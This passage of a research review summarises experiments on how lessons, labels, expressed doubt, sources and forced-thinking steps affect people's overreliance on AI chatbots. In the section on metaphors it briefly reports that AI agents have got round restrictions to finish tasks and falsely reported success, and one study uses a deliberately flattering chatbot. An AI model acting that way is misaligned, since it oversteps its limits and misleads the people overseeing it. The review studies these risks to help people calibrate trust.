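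Taking longer didn't help students tell right solutions from wrong ones either. The more time they spent on the wrong solutions, the more of those they tended to reject, but the same was true of the right solutions. Rejecting a wrong solution is also of limited use to someone who can't find the right one. After rejecting 69 wrong solutions, students got the puzzle right only 22 times.

A more elaborate lesson had a more encouraging result. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had 141 Americans play the part of an LLM in training. They went through simplified versions of the three main stages of training by predicting the next word, imitating example answers, and picking the better of two replies. Another 133 people watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to give to charity, hand over money for no particular reason,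 or book a certain hotel.

The odds that the chatbot would succeed were 42% lower for people who had done the role-play, though the true reduction could plausibly be as small as 4% or as large as 65%. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so a general loss of trust probably doesn't explain the difference.

But resisting persuasion only helps if people can tell which requests to resist. The role-play group was less likely to pay the scammer, but also less likely to give to Save the Children. Among people who paid, those who had done the role-play gave more to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the scammer ($43 against $61), which may mean they could tell the two apart. This is weak evidence because it leaves out everyone who refused. The tutorial also covered emotional appeals and other persuasion techniques, so knowing how LLMs are trained may not be what helped.

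#### Knowledge and overconfidence

People who know more about AI may be too sure of the work they do with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test and had them use ChatGPT on every one. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. People who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores by more. The correlation was 0.21, and 0.20 in a second study that promised a bonus for accurate self-assessment. In the second study, people who claimed more knowledge were also worse at telling which of their answers were right, but the first study did not clearly show this.

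These correlations don't show that lessons make people overconfident. They are small, accounting for about 4% of the variation, and participants rated their own knowledge. Someone who overestimates their test score may well overestimate their grasp of machine learning too. AI use didn't seem to cause the overestimation either, since people in the second study who worked without AI overestimated their scores by 3.9 points, compared with 3.8 for those who used it. The correlations do suggest that a teacher shouldn't judge an AI course by how confident people feel at the end. Puppart and Aru's students said they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they then rejected more of its correct answers.

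### Warning labels and disclaimers

Warning labels are popular with companies and legislators because they cost almost nothing and reach every user. They are meant to remind people of an AI's weaknesses when they are about to forget them.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested labels on a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters people and agrees with them even when they are wrong. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their conduct as reasonable. Some saw no label, while others saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or the same warning with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

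Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two explicit warnings made people trust it less, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the kind of trust, and see it as less objective. But no label clearly changed how much people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise and make amends.

The explicit warnings may still have reduced people's belief that they were in the right by up to about 0.2 standard deviations, but not by much more. The researchers had decided beforehand that 0.15 was enough to matter. One explanation they offer for why the warnings didn't do more is that flattery works by making people feel understood and cared for, and people felt this just as strongly with a warning on the screen. Another is that people readily believe others fall for flattery but doubt that they do themselves.

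Some warnings don't change what people think of a chatbot. In *AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, 508 people read a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. A general call for scepticism may do harm. In two experiments described in TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people AI advice on classifying images and deliberately made the advice worse as the experiment went on. Urging people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

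#### A reminder to verify

The disclaimer with the best result included instructions on what to do. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions and estimate how many beans were in two jars. They answered on their own, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers prepared good and bad advice and showed people a random mixture. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem.

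On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder followed more of the good advice and less of the bad, and the ratio between the two improved significantly. Lessons and labels rarely improve calibration in this way. In the jar task, the reminder only made people move less towards the advice, good or bad.

People may have been able to act on the reminder only for the logic questions. They could reread an argument to look for the flaw, but they had no way to count beans hidden in the middle of a jar. If so, a reminder to verify will help a lawyer who can look up a citation more than a patient who has no way to check a diagnosis.

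The evidence is still thin. It comes from only two logic questions, and the reminder didn't detectably improve people's final scores. Bo and colleagues also worry about alarm fatigue, where people see a warning so often that they stop noticing it. Their participants saw the reminder four times in about ten minutes, but a daily chatbot user would see it thousands of times, mostly under answers that are fine.

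### Training on where AI fails

Training people on particular failures should work better than a general warning, because it gives them a reason to doubt some answers and not others. In an earlier experiment, people were much less likely to accept an answer when they thought the question was hard for the chatbot.

Puppart and Aru cite two earlier trials that support this idea. In 2021, Chiang and Yin found that a short text warning that an AI system did worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced overreliance. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel reported that a five-minute text about AI reduced both overreliance and underreliance. However, Puppart and Aru point out that such experiments used simulated AI systems, and people may trust a chatbot differently.

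The most useful recent trial gave people practice as well as information. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) worked with 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 of whom attended a two-hour workshop. At the workshop, pupils learned how LLMs work and discussed common problems in the answers LLMs give. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, and rewrote it if necessary.

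Two days later, all 116 pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but nobody told the pupils that half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
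| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils became more suspicious mainly of incomplete prompts, though the difference between the two drops in the first two rows could be chance. There is better evidence that these pupils judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. Their opinion of an answer depended more on whether the prompt had been complete, and complete prompts did produce better answers. Pupils without the workshop also did about four points worse when they replaced a complete prompt with their own, apparently because they didn't know what had to stay in it. Workshop pupils lost nothing by doing so.

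People who picture AI as a butler can be expected to write incomplete prompts, and the workshop is the only one of these remedies that addresses this weakness of the butler picture. Nobody asked the pupils how they pictured AI, so the workshop may have improved their prompts without changing that picture.

Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than pupils at random, and they had no measure of pupils' ability in science. Twenty-seven pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If these were mostly weaker pupils, the workshop will look more effective than it was. Both groups also scored poorly, considering that every pupil had a chatbot.

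The pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI hardly changed after the workshop and didn't predict their behavior or scores. A school that judged the workshop by these answers would probably have concluded that it failed.

Lists of failures also go out of date. Teaching people that chatbots are bad at arithmetic would have been useful a few years ago, but might now lead them to reject correct answers. The habit of asking what information a chatbot needs should stay useful longer. Trainers might not know where AGI fails, so they might have no list to teach.

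### Letting people look for faults

People might learn a chatbot's limits better by finding them for themselves. Experts do something like this when they try to make a model misbehave, which they call red teaming.

In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (2026), Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues asked 254 people in the United States to check whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair answers. The participants held 551 conversations with it, mostly about subjects related to their everyday use, and flagged any problems. They often did not find the problems they expected.

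On average, people thought the chatbot was more trustworthy after looking for its faults than before, whether or not they had found any. People who had trusted it more at the start needed the exercise more, but they were also less likely to flag problems, so they probably benefited less from it.

According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, many participants used a round of trick questions to judge the chatbot for themselves, and assumed it was reliable if it passed. They tended to look for obvious problems, such as political favouritism or help with crimes. Someone could confirm that a chatbot won't explain how to build a bomb and never notice a subtle bias in its job advice.

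Finding no fault in a chatbot is a good reason to trust it only if the search would probably have found a fault that was there. Suppose Maya thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot is biased against older job applicants. If her questions would expose such a bias nine times in ten and she finds nothing, she should lower her estimate to about 9%. If they would expose it only one time in ten, she should lower it only to about 47%. People who ask a chatbot a few obvious questions would probably miss a bias like this, but they may feel as if they had tested it thoroughly.

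Trusting a chatbot more after finding faults in it is harder to justify. Perhaps these people had expected worse, as contrast theory would suggest. They had also just used a fluent and helpful chatbot, and that alone might have raised their ratings. Researchers could separate the effect of looking for faults from the effect of using the chatbot by having another group simply chat with it.

Fault-finding would probably work better if people were shown the right answers. Jones and colleagues found that people adjusted to an assistant's reliability only when they learned the right answers. A trainer could choose some questions the chatbot gets right and some it gets wrong, let people guess which are which, and then reveal the answers. This would still work only for faults the trainer already knew about.

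### Choosing a different metaphor

The most common advice about metaphors is to call AI a tool. A tool has no feelings or intentions, so people who think of AI as one will presumably stay in charge and keep checking the results.

Little evidence suggests that presenting AI as a tool helps people trust it the right amount. People who called AI a tool trusted it about as much as others did, and a video presenting LLMs as tools didn't reduce how often people followed an LLM's wrong answers. Fernandes and colleagues asked the 246 people in their first study to describe how they had used ChatGPT. The researchers classified 53 as having used it strictly as a tool, to check answers they had already worked out, and 31 as having treated it as a partner. Both groups overestimated their scores by about five points. The comparison is rough, because people chose how to use ChatGPT and the group averages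 aren't quite consistent with the overall average. But it gives no sign that thinking of AI as a tool makes people better judges of their own work.

Calling AI a "tool" may also mislead people. A calculator is a tool, and hardly anyone checks its sums. People who think of AI as that sort of tool could trust it more than people who think of it as a trainee. The word also doesn't help people tell which answers to doubt.

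The word "tool" fits even less well when an AI agent works for hours on its own. A hammer does nothing when you put it down, and it doesn't report on its own work. Agents have got round restrictions to finish a task and have falsely reported success, and someone who thinks of an agent as a tool would have no reason to look out for either. Calling an agent a tool does leave responsibility with the people who build and use it, but a company could keep that advantage without the word by naming the person responsible.

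*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) proposes thinking of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople instead of companions or assistants. Everyone knows that a salesperson, unlike a butler, works for somebody else. The comparison might therefore protect people from flattery and biased recommendations. It might also lead them to doubt a correct diagnosis, and it wouldn't help them recognise an honest mistake. Nobody has yet tested whether it improves calibration.

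Changing how people picture an AI can, in some cases, reduce how much they rely on it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people used an AI system less when writing if they had first learned about values it might have. This approach has the advantage of not interrupting people while they write. But an essay has no right answer, so using less of the AI's text isn't necessarily an improvement. Writers may have kept their own opinions, or they may have turned down better sentences.

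### Choosing a remedy

The cheap remedies usually have the weakest evidence. Researchers also tested nearly all of them immediately after applying them, so how long the effects last is mostly unknown.

| Remedy | Cost | Longest delay before testing | Did people get better at telling right from wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text on how AI works | About four minutes per person | None | No, and possibly worse |
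| Role-play of a model's training | An interactive tutorial | None | Unclear |
| Label describing a fault | Almost nothing | None | Not tested |
| Reminder to verify | Almost nothing, plus users' time | None | Yes on logic questions, no on estimates |
| Workshop with practice | Two hours, a teacher and exercises | Two days | Probably |
| Unguided search for faults | One session per person | None | Not tested, but trust rose |
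| New metaphor | Almost nothing | None | No good evidence |

A school or employer that can spare two hours should probably run a workshop built around the tasks people will do, and test the participants again after a month or two. A company with millions of users can't do that, but it can reasonably remind them to verify answers on tasks where they have some way of checking, as long as it doesn't treat the reminder as a substitute for fixing the model. I wouldn't train people by having them search for a chatbot's faults without guidance, because they may come away trusting it more for no good reason.

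Practitioners should test how any remedy changes people's responses to the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones. If people reject more of both, by about the same amount, that is a sign the remedy has only moved them from overreliance to underreliance.

This matters more as AI improves. Suppose a chatbot is right 90 times out of 100, and students use and reject its answers at the rates Puppart and Aru found. Those who had read the full text would accept about 5 wrong answers and reject 33 right ones. Those who hadn't would accept about 6 wrong answers and reject 17 right ones. The text would save students from less than one wrong answer but lead them to reject 16 more right ones, which is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is more than 20 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That could be true for drug doses but is unlikely for maths homework.

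## Remedies that act while people are using AI

A remedy built into a chatbot can apply to a single answer, whereas a short lesson on how ChatGPT works can only make students warier of its answers in general. If the chatbot flagged the answers most likely to be wrong, people could check those and accept the rest. This would work only if the flags were accurate and people responded to them by checking.

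### Expressing doubt

The simplest way for an AI to flag uncertainty is to say it in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A third group saw the answers without either kind of phrase, and a fourth saw no AI answers.

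| Share of final answers that were correct | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people avoided many of its errors without rejecting more of its right answers. They still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Impersonal doubt had weaker effects, which could be due to chance. First-person doubt also raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. The researchers had planned to test overall accuracy, but not to analyse the AI's right and wrong answers separately.

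The researchers had added the doubt at random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. It probably helped by prompting people to look things up. People without AI said they had searched the internet themselves for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people whose AI never expressed doubt. In the first-person group, the figure was 34% when the answer expressed doubt and 23% when it didn't. Seeing doubt in some answers may also have reminded people to check others. When the AI was wrong but expressed no doubt, people in this group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for those who never saw any doubt.

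Expressing doubt at random would be less useful with a more accurate AI. Within the first-person group, expressing doubt raised people's accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 or 4 points when the AI was right. On these rough estimates, random doubt does more harm than good once the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. An accurate chatbot therefore needs to express doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues say current LLMs cannot do this reliably. However, models do have some of the necessary information. Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than people did.

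The exact wording used to express confidence also affects how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which used trivia questions, people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% that began "I'm pretty confident it's". Many English speakers would use the last two interchangeably, so a developer who chooses phrases by intuition could easily convey the wrong amount of confidence.

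First-person doubt barely changed how trustworthy people thought the search engine was (3.86 out of 5, against 3.90 without doubt), but it made them less willing to use it (2.91 against 3.25). The videos about LLMs, by contrast, changed what people believed but not how much they relied on an LLM's answers. A company may want to leave out first-person doubt so that its product doesn't seem less appealing. Microsoft nevertheless includes first-person doubt in its design guidance, and warns that remedies for overreliance can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

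#### How finely to mark doubt

A long answer may be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so it seems sensible to mark doubt in more detail. Villavicencio and colleagues compared a plain answer with three ways of marking doubt. The first was a bar showing a single score for the whole answer. The second was a diagram that divided the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The third shaded individual words red, with darker shades for words the model had given a lower probability.

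The shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and the increase was about the same for right and wrong answers. Perhaps people found the unshaded words reassuring. A word's probability is also a poor guide to whether a statement is true. A model may split its probability about evenly between "big" and "large", which would make either word look doubtful. It may also give a false date a probability near 100%.

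The diagram made people check less. Those who saw it clicked on links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw plain answers, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues worry that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking. But people with the diagram searched for 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones, while people with plain answers showed no clear difference. Those with the diagram may have mostly skipped searches they didn't need, since they were about as accurate as people with plain answers (64.6% against 65.7%).

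None of the displays improved accuracy. The experiment can't show whether the level of detail caused the differences, because each display also used its own graphics and method of estimating uncertainty. The researchers chose not to correct the model's overconfidence, so better estimates might have helped more.

### Explanations and sources

An AI's explanation gives people reasoning they can check for mistakes, but they often don't check it closely and instead take its fluency or mere presence as a sign that the AI is competent. LLMs can explain wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Companies also train LLMs partly on people's ratings, and people tend to prefer detailed explanations, so training can reward satisfying explanations even when they are false.

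*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources on 308 people. Each person answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, after seeing responses from a fictional LLM that was right half the time. Some responses gave only an answer, while others added an explanation, three clickable sources or both. The researchers produced explanations for the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct.

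| What the response included | Agreement when the LLM was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers and seem to have increased it with right ones. That increase, taken alone, could be due to chance, but the effect of sources clearly depended on whether the LLM's answer was right. Agreement with wrong answers is high in the first row because the study used questions that most people get wrong.

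The best combination of sources and explanations depends on how accurate the LLM is. In this experiment, people got 53% of their answers right with sources alone and 52% with both sources and explanations. If they agreed at the same rates with an LLM that was right 90% of the time, they would score 69% with sources alone, 72% with explanations alone and 74% with both. Explanations would still increase overreliance, but they would also lead people to accept more right answers, and that effect would be larger.

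#### Why sources helped only a little

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. The links still made people more confident in their final answers, even when the LLM was wrong. When it was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% of the time if they didn't. Some of this difference may come from the kind of person who opens sources. Most people who opened one still got these questions wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Outside the laboratory, chatbots may cite sources that don't support what they say.

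People also noticed some contradictions. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting inconsistencies for users. This should help as long as contradictory answers are usually wrong.

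#### When checking an explanation is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people overrely on AI when checking costs more than it seems to be worth. In a simple version of their argument, if the AI has a probability $p$ of being wrong, an error would cost the user $L$, and checking costs $c$ and always finds the error, then it makes sense to check when

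$$pL > c$$

If an error would waste an hour and the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking is worth up to six minutes. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, checking is worth only 36 seconds. An explanation can therefore reduce overreliance if it makes checking much faster. As AI improves, checking has to get faster too, or people will reasonably stop doing it.

Researchers tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, using mazes. An AI suggested which of four exits was the right one, and was correct 80% of the time. In some versions it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall if the exit was wrong. The highlighted path had no clear effect on overreliance for small and medium mazes, but reduced it for the largest mazes, which took a lot of work to solve unaided. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't help, because following them was also hard work.

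This helps explain why LLM explanations have had poor results. You can see at a glance that a path goes through a wall, but a false statement in a fluent paragraph looks much like a true one. A link to the exact sentence cited for a claim should help more than a link to a long article, which doesn't make checking much easier, but only if that sentence supports the claim.

*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that connects the claims in an LLM's answers about research papers to evidence in the papers. The interface led people to scrutinize the answers more critically, but they rated it significantly less usable than an ordinary interface. The researchers suggest that people may have needed more time to get used to it.

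### Forcing people to think

If people don't check an AI's output voluntarily, a designer can add a cognitive forcing function, which is a step that interrupts a quick decision to encourage a more careful one. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to consider an alternative diagnosis before settling on the obvious one.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this to AI advice. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The table shows how well the 199 people in the analysis chose the ingredient to remove.

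| | Advice shown at once | Forced thinking | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forced thinking considerably reduced overreliance but didn't make people more accurate overall, so they must have done worse on the questions the AI got right. Judging from the averages, their accuracy on those questions fell from roughly 72% to 67%. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this small loss cancelled out most of the large gain on the questions it got wrong. With a more accurate AI, forced thinking could make people's results worse.

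People rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A company that chose the design users said they preferred could easily end up with the one that protected them least from the AI's mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues warn that forced thinking could widen the gap between people who enjoy difficult thinking and people who don't. Their evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forced thinking made people who enjoy thinking 21 percentage points more likely to choose the right ingredient to remove, and the others 17 points more likely. The gap was clearer in how often people got both parts of the answer right, which rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second. Only the people who enjoy thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

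In a second experiment, cited by *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. Three methods of forcing participants to think failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among those who don't enjoy difficult thinking.

#### Questions about an AI's plan

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* notes that most research on reducing overreliance concerns decisions with right and wrong answers, and less deals with work such as writing. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested ways of forcing people to think during writing tasks. They showed 214 people an LLM's plan and draft for each of five tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind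 the plan, another had to say what would happen if one of its steps changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

The assumption questions are an attractive idea for users who picture AI as a butler. These users may not think to mention that a report is for the board rather than customers, because a good butler would already know. Asking what the plan takes for granted gives them a chance to notice what they left out.

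Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumption questions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental workload. People who answered them accepted the fewest drafts with errors, but the difference was statistically significant only against the group that got "what if" questions. It wasn't significant against the group that got no questions, which is the comparison a designer needs. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, though.

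A second analysis in the paper, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found that the assumption questions more than halved the odds of judging a draft correctly compared with no questions. In this analysis, people also seemed better at judging drafts with errors than drafts without them, which is the opposite of what the unadjusted figures show. This may be because the analysis accidentally counted wrong judgments as right ones. If so, the assumption questions roughly doubled the odds of a correct judgment, and the paper understates its result. Until someone checks the data, the paper is weak evidence either way.

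#### Slowing people down

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested six ways of making a chatbot less convenient. One required prompts of at least 20 words, and another made people write a tentative answer before the chatbot replied. A third blurred the reply unless the user held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys, which takes both hands and so prevents copying.

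All six made the 24 participants work harder, take longer and feel more ownership of what they wrote. Chen and Gero measured workload, time, ownership and memory, but not whether people accepted fewer errors. People might even be less inclined to look for mistakes in a text they feel is theirs. The 20-word minimum could lead people to supply missing background, but they could also reach 20 words without mentioning the one fact that matters.

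There can also be too much friction. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work in which people skimmed when there was too little friction and felt burdened when there was too much. A bank could reasonably make someone stop and think before an AI agent transfers their savings, but few people would put up with this every time they asked an AI for a recipe.

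### Changing how the model answers

A company can also change the answer itself. Cheng and colleagues tried this in their study of people who use LLMs as oracles. If someone asks "Should I do a PhD?", an oracular reply tells them whether to do one. A less oracular reply might offer information about PhD programmes or help them think about what they want.

The researchers reduced oracular replies by telling models that the user wanted to work the matter out for themselves, and by retraining four small models on pairs of replies to favour the less oracular one. Both methods worked about equally well, according to labels from another LLM that agreed substantially with those of two people. Just telling models to consider users' long-term goals wasn't enough. When models could choose the user's goal, the large commercial ones selected a fast answer 47% to 58% of the time.

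In a test with 198 participants, those asked for their immediate preference chose the less oracular reply 46% of the time, while those asked which reply would better help them develop their own interpretation chose it 53% of the time. The increase was clear, but 53% was not clearly more than half. Companies that train models on immediate preferences may therefore be encouraging oracular replies. Few of the people who donated their chat histories wanted an AI that tells them what to do, so a setting that lets users choose the style of reply in advance might suit them better than rating each reply.

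Cheng and colleagues measured replies and preferences, but not whether people made better decisions or relied less on the model. An LLM can also influence someone without giving a verdict, for example by listing four reasons to do a PhD and one against. That reply would count as less oracular, but it might be harder to resist because it looks neutral.

Companies could also make their chatbots less flattering. The three-week trial of flattering, challenging and balanced chatbots suggests that companies shouldn't simply make a chatbot argue, though the trial counted how often people asked for verdicts, not how often they accepted errors. The experiment with a warm chatbot suggests that a plainer style might reduce overreliance but also make people accept fewer right answers.

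### What can replace feedback

Jones and colleagues found that people adjusted to an assistant's reliability only when they learned the correct answers. Expressing doubt, citing sources and making people think give them reasons to question an answer, but feedback shows them whether they were right to do so.

People usually get no feedback on a chatbot's answers because they ask it questions they can't answer themselves. Even when they do learn whether an answer was right, it may be too late to be much help. Someone who gets bad tax advice in March may hear from the tax office two years later, and by then the company has probably replaced the model.

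One substitute is a practice period. Before the main maze tasks, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people practice mazes, some with an AI that made occasional mistakes, and told them immediately whether each answer was correct. They added the practice because people in early trials behaved erratically until they got used to the AI. Everyone practiced, so the studies don't show how much it helped, but an employer could easily do the same.

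Another substitute is a spot check, in which people ask the AI questions whose answers they already know. An accountant could give a chatbot 20 of last year's client questions and compare its answers with her own. The questions should be typical of her work, since a chatbot that handles simple tax returns well may still get inheritance tax wrong. They should also be private, because a model may have learned the answers to published questions during training.

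The number of questions she needs depends on how often the AI makes mistakes. If its error rate is $e$, the chance of finding at least one error in $n$ questions is

$$1 - (1-e)^n$$

If an AI gets 10% of its answers wrong, a user who checks 22 of them has a 90% chance of finding an error. If it gets 1% wrong, she would need to check 230 for the same chance. If she checks 20 answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. Spot checks can therefore quickly show that an AI is unreliable, but it takes many more of them to establish that it is very reliable.

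Spot checks can test whether users notice errors as well as whether the AI makes them. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted plausible errors in an LLM's replies and looked for them in people's finished quizzes, article summaries and trip plans. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 77 people took part, and those who relied on the LLM too much often copied whole paragraphs and didn't read the task properly at the start. Some hesitated over an error before accepting it.

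The experiment used planted errors to measure overreliance, but an employer could also use them for training by showing people afterwards which errors they missed. The employer should tell people that such exercises take place and keep the errors out of real work, where someone might act on them. The exercise should also include plenty of correct statements, so people don't learn to reject everything.

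A user who has no known answers to check a model against can ask it the same question in two separate conversations. This takes little effort and can reveal some errors, because if the answers conflict, at least one is wrong. Agreement doesn't show that the answers are right, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

People could spot-check an AGI only on questions they could already answer. A perfect score on those would be weak evidence that it also answers correctly when nobody can check, and questions of that kind might be the main reason for using AGI.

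### Choosing between the remedies

Most of these experiments used an AI that was wrong a quarter to half of the time. When the AI is more accurate, a remedy's effect on underreliance matters more. A company with an accurate chatbot should probably start with sources that link directly to the supporting passage, and reserve forced thinking for decisions where an error would be serious. Before adding expressions of doubt, the company should test whether they appear mainly on wrong answers.

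| Remedy | Effect on overreliance | Effect on underreliance | Cost | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person doubt | Reduced | No clear change | Less willingness to use the AI | Fair: one large experiment, with doubt added at random |
| Shading of doubtful words | Probably increased | Probably reduced | Distracting for some users | Limited: one experiment |
| Diagram of doubtful arguments | No clear change | No clear change | Less checking, perhaps harmlessly | Limited: one experiment |
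| Written explanation | Increased | Reduced | More to read | Good: several experiments agree |
| Clickable sources | Reduced | Probably reduced | Up to half a minute per question | Fair: one large experiment, with mostly accurate sources |
| Explanation that is quick to check | Reduced on hard tasks | Not clear | Works only where errors are easy to see | Good for mazes, little elsewhere |
| Forced thinking before a decision | Reduced in one experiment, not in another | Probably increased | Seems more complex | Mixed |
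| Questions about a plan's assumptions | Unclear | Unclear | Extra questions | Weak: two analyses conflict |
| Less convenient chatbot | Not measured | Not measured | More work and time | Weak: 24 people |
| Less oracular replies | Not measured | Not measured | Less popular at first sight | Weak for reliance |
| Feedback on correctness | Reduced | Reduced | Someone must know the answer | Good in the laboratory |
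| Spot checks with known answers | Should reduce it | Should reduce it | Time to prepare and repeat them | Indirect |
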